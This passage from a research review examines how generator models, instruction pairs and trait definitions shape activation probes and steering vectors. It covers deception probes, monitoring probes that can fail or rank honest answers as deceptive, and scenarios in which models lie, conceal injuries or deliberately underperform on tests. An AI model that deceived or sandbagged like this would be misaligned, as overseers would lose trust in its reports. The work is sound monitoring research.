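| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.43 |

Gemma's stories more than doubled the arousal correlation in both targets. Apertus also did better with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the explanation can't just be that a model represents its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but they did not check. Apertus's stories were also longer, averaging about 215 words compared with 144 for Gemma's. Each generator wrote only one set, so some of the difference could be chance.

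Valence looks stable across generators only if one compares the best layers. At layer 12 of the Gemma target, the correlation was 0.06 with Apertus's stories and 0.77 with Gemma's. At layer 13, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.80. At layer 20 of the Apertus target, the correlation was 0.62 with Apertus's stories and 0.20 with Gemma's. Someone who fixed the layer in advance could therefore have found a strong valence axis with one generator and almost none with the other.

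van der Ben and colleagues argue that the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors does not depend on who wrote the stories, because the similarities between layers follow much the same pattern for both sets. That doesn't follow. All of those comparisons are between layers within one set of stories, and two sets could show the same pattern across layers while producing quite different vectors.

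The arousal result also needs caution, because the vectors can contain information about arousal even when the second component correlates weakly with it. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, used 205,200 stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract vectors for the same 171 emotions from the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The second component correlated at 0.67 with arousal, but the median fell to 0.43 when Hollowell repeated the component analysis on random subsets of 27 emotions, with the same stories and target model. A fit that combined several components reached 0.89. So changing the generator might alter which component reflects arousal without removing arousal from the vectors.

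Hollowell used the same generator as an earlier study, Claude, so that differences between the target models would not be confused with differences in the text they read. This design is sensible for comparing targets, but it means that all the results are about emotion as Claude writes it. Hollowell calls the effect of using another generator "genuinely open" and proposes writing the whole collection again with a second model or with human authors.

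### Probe accuracy with four generators

The most detailed comparison is in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026), a study of how many synthetic conversations are enough to train a monitoring probe. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B each wrote both positive and negative examples, so the label did not indicate which model wrote an example.

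Checkervarty tested probes for three concepts on 6,462 conversations in fourteen evaluation sets. The high-stakes probe detects situations in which a lot could go wrong, the harm probe detects replies that could hurt someone, and the instruction-following probe detects replies that do what the user asked. The high-stakes and harm probes have four sets each, and the instruction-following probe has six. The high-stakes sets include medical transcripts and logs of a model calling software tools. Each instruction-following set covers a different type of failure, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or answering the previous question again.

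The main target was Gemma-3-27B-IT. The probe scores each token at layer 32 and takes a weighted average of the scores. Checkervarty trained it on 10 to 590 examples, with eight random draws at each size. Training on the evaluation distributions gave an AUROC of about 0.98 for each concept. The target's activations therefore contain enough information for a good probe, and a lower AUROC points to a problem with the generated examples.

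The generators worked from either a general prompt, with a definition and one example, or a detailed prompt that also described the kinds of conversation in the evaluation sets. These are the average AUROCs with detailed prompts:

| Generator | High-stakes, 80 examples | High-stakes, 590 | Harm, 80 | Harm, 590 | Instruction following, 80 | Instruction following, 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
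| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.802 | 0.857 | 0.803 | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.913 | 0.928 | 0.888 | 0.907 | 0.724 | 0.932 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.919 | 0.926 | 0.867 | 0.896 | 0.695 | 0.841 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.602 | 0.710 |
| Highest minus lowest | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.201 | 0.222 |

The choice of generator hardly matters for high-stakes situations, but it determines whether a probe for instruction following is useful or poor. With 590 examples from DeepSeek, the instruction-following probe ranks a negative example above a positive one about 7% of the time, compared with about 29% with Nemotron's examples.

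No generator is best overall. Llama's data gave the best high-stakes probes at both dataset sizes in the table and the worst harm probes. On instruction following, probes from Llama's data scored 0.08 higher than those from DeepSeek's with 80 examples, but 0.05 lower with 590. Nemotron is several times the size of Llama and GPT-OSS, yet its data produced the worst instruction-following probes. It also produced the best harm probes at 80 examples. The steady improvement with size that Feng and colleagues found among small Qwen models evidently doesn't extend to large generators from different companies.

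The rankings also changed with the prompt. With the general prompt and 590 examples, Llama's harm probes scored 0.891, close to DeepSeek's 0.894, but with the detailed prompt they ranked last. Llama's instruction-following probes got worse with more data from the same generator. With the general prompt, they reached 0.778 at 80 examples, then fell to 0.712 at 590. This may be because the probes learned a regularity in Llama's examples that is absent from real conversations, but Checkervarty did not test that explanation.

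Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Checkervarty estimates a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01 for the change from one training size to the next, so the order of the three lower high-stakes scores at 590 examples means little. The gaps in instruction following are far larger than this error. But each generator wrote only one set of 600 examples per concept and prompt, and any two draws of 590 from the same set share at least 580 examples. The eight draws therefore don't measure how much the result would change if the same generator wrote a new set.

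### Why instruction following is more sensitive

Checkervarty's explanation for why the three concepts have different data needs may also explain why some are more sensitive than others to which model writes the examples. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the other kinds in the same generated set. The median AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instruction following.

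A high-stakes probe can thus learn most of what it needs about medical dialogues from chatbot conversations, so a generator's other examples can make up for poor medical dialogues. An instruction-following probe benefits less from other kinds of examples, because learning to recognise a needless refusal doesn't help it much to recognise a reply that contradicts a document. It needs good examples of every kind, so a generator that gets one kind wrong leaves a gap. For example, one of the six kinds involves replies that exaggerate what a text said, and the generated sets contained too few examples of one class to train a probe on that kind alone.

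The number of examples needed follows the same pattern. When the training examples matched the kind of conversation in the test, the probe needed a median of about 11 examples to reach half of its eventual improvement for instruction following, and 7 for harm and high-stakes situations. When the training set mixed all kinds of conversation, it needed 117 for instruction following, 18 for harm and 8 for high-stakes situations.

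### How a large effect can have a small share of the variance

Checkervarty concludes that a probe's need for data depends on what it monitors and hardly on the generator. This seems hard to square with a gap of 0.222. The conclusion rests on a curve fitted to the AUROC at each training size n:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (m/n)^k)

Here L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, k is its steepness, and m is the half-gain size, the number of examples that gives half of the total improvement. An analysis of variance divides the differences in log m and in U among the possible causes. Across 383 curves from four target models, the evaluation set, which also determines the concept, accounted for 42% to 45% of the variance in log m, and the generator accounted for 3% to 5%. For U, the evaluation set's share was 27% and the generator's was close to zero.

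A probe's accuracy with a given amount of data depends on both m and U. Suppose two curves start at 0.5, approach 0.95 and have a steepness of 1, but the first has a half-gain size of 30 and the second has one of 600. Their AUROCs at 590 examples are 0.93 and 0.72, even though U is the same. The fits are also uncertain when a curve is still rising, because increasing U and m together can fit the same points almost equally well. With detailed prompts, both DeepSeek's and Nemotron's instruction-following curves were still rising at 590 examples.

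The generator's share also reflects only its average advantage across all the evaluation sets, targets and prompts. If one generator is better for harm and another for instruction following, their advantages can cancel. In the same kind of calculation on the AUROCs in the table above, the concept accounts for about 79% of the variance at 80 examples, the generator for 3%, and particular pairings of the two for the rest. Yet the choice of generator changed the instruction-following score by 0.20 at that size. At 590 examples, the shares are 37% for the concept, 18% for the generator and 45% for pairings.

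Checkervarty's analysis puts such pairings into a residual, which makes up 51% of the variance in log m. Noise from the random draws explains 22 percentage points of the residual. The other 29 could include strong effects of particular generators on particular evaluation sets, and effects unrelated to the generator.

When the analysis covers instruction following alone, however, the generator accounts for 22% to 25% of the variance in log m, slightly more than the evaluation set, but still only 2% to 3% of the variance in U. This analysis leaves out every curve that was essentially flat, which leaves only 144 of the 192 curves. Most of the flat curves come from training sets that never raised the probe above chance. Some of those failures are due to the smallest target, Llama-3.2-1B, which hardly learned the concept, but any generator whose data failed completely would also drop out of the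 comparison.

So the variance analysis supports Checkervarty's claim about data needs, at least on average over the three concepts, but it isn't evidence that every generator is good enough.

### When the choice matters

A concept like high-stakes situations is the clearest case where the generator hardly matters, because training on one kind of example works for the others. Even so, Checkervarty found that the difference-of-means directions for different kinds of high-stakes conversation were close to right angles, though a direction from one kind could classify the others with an AUROC of 0.95. Two generators might likewise produce equally accurate probes that point in quite different directions. That difference would be acceptable for a monitor, but not for a study that interprets the angles between concepts.

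The choice of generator matters most for concepts made up of several dissimilar behaviours, such as instruction following and possibly many character traits. It also matters when a conclusion depends on a finer feature of the vectors, such as their second principal component, or on a small margin between two methods. Generator rankings change with the concept and the amount of data, so success with one trait is poor evidence that a generator will do well with another. Checkervarty recommends testing it again each time.

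There is less evidence for persona vectors. Feng and colleagues changed the generator but reported no cosines. Fichtel and colleagues did report cosines, but human answers and a fixed template supply much of the contrast in their method. The instructions given to the generator may matter as much as the choice of generator. When Checkervarty gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro five different prompts for the same evaluation set, the resulting probes differed by up to 0.23 in AUROC, about the same as the largest gap between generators.

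## How much depends on the wording of the instructions?

A single generator can write many different instructions for the same trait. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* that the choice of instruction mattered far more for deception probes than the layer or the sentences that the target model read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote nearly all of the instructions, so the result is about variation within one generator rather than differences between generators.

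### Fifty-seven pairs of instructions

The method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). It puts two contrasting instructions before the same simple statements. In the default pair, one instruction is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other asks for a deceptive person instead. Each statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, is presented as the target model's own response. A logistic probe is then trained on the activations over the statement to predict which instruction preceded it.

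Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of each statement. The probe receives the activations for "The blue whale is the", for example, but not for the words that make the statement true or false.

Claude wrote two groups of pairs. The first has 23 pairs and draws on a 1991 taxonomy of deception. Sixteen target types of deception such as white lies, bluffing, concealment and forgery, and seven are controls for non-deceptive behaviour such as joking or role-play. The second group has 34 pairs, which express the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty as an identity, a role, a short command, a repeated command or a long paragraph. One of the 34 is a close copy of the default pair.

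The wording of the requests visibly affected what Claude wrote. For the second group, Natarajan and colleagues asked for pairs that differed as little as possible, ideally by swapping "honest" for "dishonest". Claude did this rather mechanically, and one dishonest instruction tells the assistant to report information "exactly as it isn't". For the taxonomy, they asked for an honest instruction that showed the opposite of each type of deception, so Claude had to decide what the opposite was. For evasion, it chose "Answer directly and concisely", which adds brevity to the contrast. Ten of the sixteen honest instructions don't use a word like "true" or "honest". The dishonest instruction is longer in thirteen of the sixteen pairs, and dishonest instructions average about 11 words while honest ones average about 8. Using the same responses with both instructions doesn't remove such differences.

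Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the rule for choosing tokens. They scored every probe on the same 150 responses, 50 from each of three deception datasets, and divided the variance in AUROC among the four factors:

| Factor | Options | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | Up to 57 | 70.6% |
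| Layer | 3 | 2.7% |
| Set of facts | 12 | 2.5% |
| Rule for choosing tokens | 5 | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | | 23.6% |

### What the 70.6% measures

A share of variance doesn't measure how far apart the probes' scores were. If every pair had scored between 0.70 and 0.72, the choice of pair could still have accounted for 70.6% of the variance. The lay summary of the conference version, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attributes 70% of the detector's "performance" to the instructions, which is a different and much stronger claim.

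The share also depends on which alternatives the researchers tried. They tested layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers. Including a very early layer would probably have produced some poor probes and made the choice of layer look more important.

The facts were unlikely to have much effect, because they are the same at both poles and most of their influence cancels. One of the twelve sets contains no facts, only the tokens that mark the start of a response. Natarajan and colleagues take the small effect as a sign that the probes capture an intent to deceive and not the content of particular statements. That may be true, but the design would give the same result if the probes captured something else about the instructions, such as their tone or length, which also differ between the poles.

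A more serious uncertainty is whether the seven control pairs were included. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 of the 10,260 possible combinations of 57 pairs, twelve sets of facts, five token rules and three layers, but they don't specify which pairs they used. A probe trained to detect joking should detect deception poorly, so including the controls would widen the spread between pairs for a reason unrelated to the wording of deception instructions.

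The effect could be large. Suppose that the 50 deception pairs had an average AUROC of 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the seven controls averaged 0.50 with the same standard deviation. The variance between pairs would be

0.05² + (7/57)(50/57)(0.85 − 0.50)² ≈ 0.0157

If this were 70.6% of the total variance, all other sources would contribute about 0.0065. Without the controls, the variance between pairs would be 0.0025, and its share would fall to about 28% (0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0065)). These AUROCs are invented, and the analysis may not have included the controls. But until someone repeats the analysis on the deception pairs alone, 70.6% is a shaky estimate of how much the wording of those pairs matters.

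The 70.6% combines variance from the wording of the instructions with variance from their meaning, since telling a white lie and forging evidence are different behaviors. The 34 general pairs are closer to a test of wording because most of them are paraphrases of an instruction to be honest or dishonest.

The correlations between probes suggest that the directions depend on more than the meaning of the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues compared the taxonomy probes' scores on the same responses and sorted the probes into clusters. Evasion, exaggeration, false alarm, forgery, trick and white lie formed one cluster, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.97. The probes for false alarms and white lies gave similar scores even though inventing a problem is not very similar to sparing someone's feelings. Partial truth and concealment, which seem closer to evasion, were in another cluster with overt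 lies. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the clusters as a few underlying directions of deceptive intent. Shared features of Claude's wording could also have produced the clusters, and they acknowledge that a pair might succeed for reasons unrelated to the type of deception it names.

Even a smaller spread would be a problem when comparing generators. Suppose two generators are equally good, and the AUROCs from each one's pairs have a standard deviation of 0.08. If each contributes a single pair, the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.11. Averaging over five pairs from each would reduce it to about 0.05. A study that takes one short set of instructions from each generator can therefore find a gap unrelated to the generators' habits.

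### How much can a better pair help?

The default pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets in Gemma 2 9B, and the best single pair reached 0.721. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair using validation responses excluded from the final test, though those responses came from three of the ten datasets.

They also picked the best taxonomy pair separately for each dataset, after seeing how all of them scored on it. The average then rose to 0.797. These are some of the results behind that average:

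| Dataset | Default pair | Best taxonomy pair for that dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Deliberate underperformance on tests | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing a user of a claim | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to lie and compares their answers with what they otherwise state to be true. The gain on its known-facts set is large partly because the default probe, with an AUROC of 0.374, usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Reversing its scores would have given 0.626, only 0.071 below the better pair's AUROC. But anyone using the probe as a monitor could reverse its scores only if they knew in advance that they were the wrong way round.

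Natarajan and colleagues looked at individual answers to understand the reversal. In a scenario about Boeing where telling the truth conflicts with loyalty to the company, the default probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on the overt-lie pair did not. They suggest that the default probe may respond to a model stepping outside its assigned role, whether or not it tells the truth. The default probe also often flagged harmless fiction. A direction for "pretending to be someone" could produce both errors. Both prompts in the default pair begin with "Pretend", but only the deceptive one asks the model to play a character unlike its usual self.

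Choosing the best probe on the test data inflates its score. The known-facts set has about 84 honest and 125 deceptive answers, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.036. If sixteen equally good probes had independent errors of that size, the best would score about 0.06 too high. The real probes score the same answers and often agree, so the inflation should be smaller. It can't explain a gain of 0.323, but it could account for part of the gains of only a few hundredths on other datasets.

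The 0.797 is therefore what a user could achieve by knowing which pair suits each kind of deception. Experiments on synthetic data in the conference version suggest that this is possible when the type of deception is known in advance. A company might know the type if it is worried about one in particular, such as a model hiding its abilities during tests. For a general-purpose monitor, the gain of 0.032 from the best single pair is a more realistic guide. Both results fall well short of probes trained on examples from the evaluation datasets themselves, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

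### Detecting the instruction or the lie

A more basic objection to these probes applies however well the instructions are worded. Their training labels record whether the model was told to deceive, not whether it lied. Apollo Research, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues developed the original probe, noted that the probe might partly detect text related to deception instead of text that deceives.

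Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a formula for how often the two labels agree. Let d₁ be the share of cases in which the model lies after the honest instruction, and d₂ the share in which it lies after the deceptive one. If the two instructions appear equally often and every answer is either true or false, the labels agree at a rate of

γ = ½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

If a model always obeys, d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1, so γ = 1 and the instruction labels match the lie labels exactly. The training data then can't be used to tell whether the probe has learned the instruction or the lie. In one of Jayabahu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases after the honest instruction and 68.8% after the deceptive one, which gives γ ≈ 0.785. The labels disagreed in about a fifth of cases, and those cases could help to determine which of the two the probe has learned.

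With fixed responses, the situation is different. If a share f of the statements is false, that share is the same after both instructions, so

γ = ½[(1 − f) + f] = 0.5

for every f. The label carries no information about whether a statement is false. This is intentional, because Natarajan and colleagues want the probe to detect intent. But in their training data, intending to deceive and having received an instruction to deceive are the same thing. A high score on held-out examples of the same kind can't distinguish them either.

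Jayabahu uses a simple game to show that a deception probe can score well even when the data contains no lies. The system prompt gives the model a secret value, either 0 or 1, and tells it to report the value truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In one version, Jayabahu inserted fixed responses that didn't mention the value, so none of them could be a lie. A probe still identified the deceptive instruction with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000 when training and test examples shared rounds of the game. When the test examples came from new rounds and used new wordings, the AUROC was 0.66 to 0.95.

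Jayabahu also tested probes on answers that the model wrote itself. Each of five differently worded instruction pairs served once as the test set, with the other four used for training. After the deceptive instruction, the model lied in some answers but not in others, which makes it possible to test whether the probe can tell them apart. Only two of the five wordings produced enough of both kinds for this test, and the AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. In the second case, the probe almost always gave higher scores to the answers in which the model did not lie. Two results are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that a probe trained to detect the instruction can do very badly at detecting lies.

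A related experiment varied the wording while keeping the model's weights the same. This time the probes were meant to read the true value of the secret, and Jayabahu trained them only on conversations with allies. In those conversations the model should always report the true value, so a probe could learn either the true value or the required answer. With rivals, the required answer is the opposite of the true value, so a probe that has learned the required answer will put the true values in reverse order.

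Jayabahu wrote fifteen versions of the instruction about rivals, from a mild hint to an absolute rule, and used one as a reference. New probes trained for each of the other fourteen had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single probe trained on the reference wording had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same conversations. For the wording with the largest gap, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986, though both were perfect on conversations with allies.

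This matters for Natarajan and colleagues' result because they also trained a new probe for each pair of instructions. They tested every probe on the same responses, so the 70.6% describes changes in the fitted probe, not in how the model represented deception during the test. Jayabahu doesn't claim that the confusion between labels explains Natarajan and colleagues' results, and the two tasks are quite different. One has a model answer with a single character in a guessing game, and the other involves a company spokesperson protecting an employer.

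Adding examples in which the possible labels disagree can help. In a Gemma model trained to lie to rivals, a truth probe fitted only to conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while one fitted to both kinds scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, but more conversations with allies could not have distinguished the intended label from the others. This method requires labelled examples of deception, which researchers may not have for a model that no one has yet caught lying. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation can also fail in other settings. When Jayabahu applied such a probe to a task in which the model had to infer the value, its score fell as low as 0.282.

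### Instructed and spontaneous deception

An instruction-pair probe might still be useful if a model that lies on its own resembles one that has been told to lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. GPT-5 mini wrote scenarios in which the model knows a fact and a user asks about it. In the instructed version, the system prompt tells the model to answer honestly or to deceive. In the spontaneous version, the system prompt only supplies a motive. In one scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory, and admitting that a machine injured someone would lead to heavy fines.

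Luikham extracted difference-of-means directions for two forms of deception, fabrication (inventing false content) and omission (leaving out relevant facts). At layer 35, with activations averaged over the response, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. The chance level is about 0.011, the typical size of the cosine between random vectors of the same dimension as this model's activations.

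The overlap is clearly not random, but it is only partial. At a cosine of 0.519, the part of one vector perpendicular to the other is about 1.6 times as long as the parallel part, and at 0.435 it is about 2.1 times as long. Comparing with random vectors may also overstate the agreement about deception, because directions from two sets of answers to similar questions might share features unrelated to deception. At the last token of the prompt, before the response begins, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008.

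A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, but the best result for a probe trained on instructed deception and tested on spontaneous deception was 0.918. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception scored 0.981. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may be subtler, so a probe that can recognise it easily recognises the more obvious instructed kind. A score of 0.918 is still good, and it counts against the view that these probes detect only the instruction.

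Finer distinctions transferred poorly. Luikham trained another set of probes to classify answers as fabricated, omissive or honest. The probes trained on instructed deception correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but almost all honest answers. If each type of deception has its own instruction, a probe may learn how a model behaves when the type is named, and fail when the same type occurs without being named.

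These results also come from one way of phrasing the instructions. Each instructed prompt contained definitions of the deception types and a short command such as "Answer questions deceptively using fabrication." If Natarajan and colleagues are right about how much the instruction pair matters, a different command could give a noticeably different cosine. Repeating Luikham's comparison with several instruction pairs could show whether the cosine of 0.519 is a stable property of the model or depends partly on that command.

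### Different directions with similar effects

The evidence from steering looks less alarming. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun compared seven prompt formats for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Each behaviour had multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model agrees with a statement. The formats used different combinations of an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer already filled in. Braun extracted a vector from 250 pairs for each behaviour in each format, then tested all the vectors on 500 questions in the same standard format.

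Vectors from different prompt formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects were similar and no format was consistently best. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations across behaviours often above 0.8. Braun concludes that the formats give different linear approximations of the same behaviour, and that how the model represents the behaviour matters more than the prompt.

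The lowest cosines exaggerate the effect of wording because Braun recorded the activations at an answer token in some formats and just before the model produced one in others. The model does different computations at those two points, so the vectors would probably differ even with identical instructions. Among the three most similar formats, which all filled in the answer and added an instruction, examples or both, the cosines were between 0.61 and 0.86. That range is a better estimate of the effect of changing the prompt alone, though these formats still differ in more than wording.

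The correlation across behaviours is also limited evidence that the vectors are equivalent. It shows that the same behaviours tend to be easy to steer with each vector, but two vectors could raise the average score for a behaviour by the same amount while changing different answers. When Braun compared effects on individual questions, the correlations varied much more and some were negative. With every format, between 29% and 43% of the questions moved in the wrong direction.

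A vector can look reliable without being any better. With formats that had an instruction and no filled-in answer, ten pairs were enough for most behaviours to produce a vector with a cosine above 0.95 to the one from the full data. The usual format, with only a filled-in answer, needed about 150 pairs to reach that level. But the vectors from the instruction formats didn't steer more reliably. Repeating an instruction probably adds the same contrast to every pair, so the average becomes stable whether or not that contrast captures the behaviour well. This could also happen in the persona-vector pipeline, which uses five pairs of instructions.

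As in the illustration with two generators, let c be the part that changes the behaviour, with length 1, and let two formats add unrelated parts u₁ and u₂, both of length r and at right angles to c and to each other:

v₁ = c + u₁, v₂ = c + u₂

cosine of v₁ with v₂ = 1 / (1 + r²)

The length of the unrelated part relative to the useful part, r, is about 0.8 for a cosine of 0.61 and about 3.6 for a cosine of 0.07. A steering test that scores only the behaviour would still give the two vectors the same score.

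The same parts can do more damage when the vector serves as a probe. The score for an activation h is then

v₁·h = c·h + u₁·h

and the second term changes from one text to the next. If u₁ responds to role-play, and honest answers in a new dataset happen to involve more role-play than deceptive ones, the probe can rank them in the wrong order. When the vector steers, u₁ adds the same constant to every activation.

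This may be why the instructions matter so much for Natarajan and colleagues' probes and so little for Braun's averages, although the studies also used different models, behaviours and tests. Luikham found a similar difference between steering and detection within one model. The vectors that steered deception best came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.604. A generator's instructions can therefore produce a good steering vector but a poor monitor.

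## How does the meaning of a trait shift between the description and the direction?

A word like "evil" covers several distinct behaviours, or facets, and each step from the word to the vector can favour some of them over others. This definitional drift is harder to notice than a difference in length or tone, because the result still looks like the trait. The earlier sections use one fixed meaning for the trait and class anything else in the direction as a nuisance feature.

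### Evil, from the definition to the score

The psychologist Roy Baumeister distinguished four roots of evil. People may do harm as a means to something else (instrumental evil), after a challenge to their pride (threatened egotism), because they think a moral cause justifies it (idealism), or for pleasure (sadism). Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a judge model to sort evil responses into these categories. Their definition of evil requires malice, so read strictly, it covers sadism and perhaps threatened egotism, but not theft for money or cruelty in the service of an ideal.

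Gemini's instruction stays fairly close to that definition, since its chess-playing Alex finds "a deep, unsettling satisfaction" in causing pain. The published questions depart from it by describing situations with something to gain. Alex finds a wallet full of cash, faces business competitors, discovers a security flaw in a major system, or advises someone on getting ahead at work. The paper's example of an evil answer, keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet, shows simple greed.

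The target model, OLMo-3-7B, then adds its own associations with villains. In one test question, Alex takes revenge on someone who hurt him deeply. In the steered continuation, the grievance disappears and Alex becomes a "perfect" psychopath who tortures and murders for fun. The judge gave this 94.8 out of 100. It also gave 81.6 to a passage that is mostly about whether its narrator is evil, a sociopath or a psychopath. Evidently, a text can score high on a rubric for how evil it seems by discussing evil as well as by depicting evil acts.

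Instrumental evil was the most common facet in the steered responses, however Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted the vector. So a definition built on malice led to a direction that mostly produces harm for gain. Each step in this process was reasonable on its own, since theft is a fair example of evil and a question about a wallet can test for it.

The questions are the most likely cause, but this is uncertain because the paper prints only a small sample of them. Threatened egotism and idealism were rare in the responses used for extraction at every stage of OLMo-3's pretraining, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues say "can be partially explained by the facets that are elicited by our extraction prompts". Sadism became more common early in pretraining even though the prompts stayed the same, so the target model also affects how common each facet is.

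### Three ways of asking for evil

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also varied how they elicited evil. The description format is the one with Alex and a hypothetical situation. In the dialogue format, the model reads short exchanges and then writes Alex's next line. In one example exchange, Alex recommends bringing up a colleague's secret "when you want them to feel scared or guilty". In the narration format, the model reads example stories and continues a new one. The prompt for those stories calls for plain, matter-of-fact prose without metaphors, which would exclude a metaphor like Gemini's chessboard.

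In OLMo-3, as in Apertus-8B, the vectors from the three formats had cosines below 0.5 with each other, but all three worked. This table gives the average rise in the evil score, out of 100, when Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered OLMo-3 with each vector and tested it in each format. Without steering, the scores were between 1.3 and 1.9.

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on narration |
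|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |
| All three pooled | +9.0 | +20.1 | +8.3 |

Only the dialogue vector's effect on narration fell short of statistical significance. From these scores alone, a researcher would have little reason to prefer one vector to another and might assume they all captured the same thing.

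The facets suggest that the trait's meaning does differ between vectors. In OLMo-3, the description vector produced more threatened egotism than the other vectors, while the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism. A monitor or safety test built on the dialogue vector might therefore respond only weakly to cruelty for its own sake.

The evidence for the finer detail is limited. The facet analysis covers only responses that scored above 50 for evil, which were probably a minority. If successful responses score about 85, an average rise of 12 points means that roughly one response in seven turned evil. The check of the facet labels against human ones was also small, with only two true cases of threatened egotism and seven of idealism, of which the judge model missed three. The pattern also changed in Apertus, where the dialogue vector produced more sadism, not less, so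 the facet depends on how the target model processes the format as well as on the format itself.

The facet mix can't easily explain cosines below 0.5, either. Suppose that every form of evil shares a component h, and that instrumental evil and sadism add components i and s. Let all three have length 1 and stand at right angles. If one vector comes from responses that are 80% instrumental and 20% sadistic, and another from the reverse, then

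v₁ = h + 0.8i + 0.2s

v₂ = h + 0.2i + 0.8s

cosine of v₁ with v₂ = 1.32 / 1.68 ≈ 0.79

Making i and s twice as long lowers the cosine only to 0.61. In this example, the cosine would fall below 0.5 only if h were close to zero. Instrumental evil predominated in all three formats, so the real mixes were probably more alike than the ones in this example. Something other than the mix must separate the vectors, and the formats differ in many other ways.

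The writer also differed between formats. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the descriptions, GPT-5.1 helped draft the dialogues, and a Llama model with its refusals removed drafted the stories. People then edited the dialogues and stories. The comparison therefore changes the format, the generator and the amount of human editing at once. It is good evidence that the way of asking affects what "evil" comes to mean, but it can't show how much of the effect is due to the generator.

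### Agreement and flattery

The meaning of "sycophancy" can shift because the word itself is ambiguous. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello et al., 2026) collects definitions from five dictionaries, all of which centre on flattery or insincere praise, usually of powerful people. AI researchers more often mean agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth. A generator's training data presumably contains many examples of both kinds of definition, so a short trait description may not determine which one it uses.

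Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used arithmetic problems and simple facts to test whether models represent the two behaviours separately. In a typical case, the user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. Agreement counts as sycophantic if the user's claim is wrong and genuine if it is right. To avoid confusing sycophancy with ignorance, they kept only problems the model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They also added praise such as "You are brilliant" to some responses, independently of whether the claim was correct.

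They then extracted a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in the early layers, where the model seems to represent only that it is agreeing. By layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07, and the directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer.

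Steering gave similar results. On average across layers, adding the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the rates of the other two behaviours by at most 1.0. Steering was less selective in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

The study's design helps produce this separation. Praise appears equally often with right and wrong claims, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. Nothing in a request to describe a sycophant requires the generator to keep the behaviours apart. In the instruction that Moskvoretskii and colleagues publish, Alex drops his opinions at the first sign of disagreement, but he also offers "enthusiastic validation" and speaks in a "warm, empty echo". Gemini added the enthusiasm and warmth to a definition that mentions only telling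 people what they want to hear and adjusting stated beliefs to suit them.

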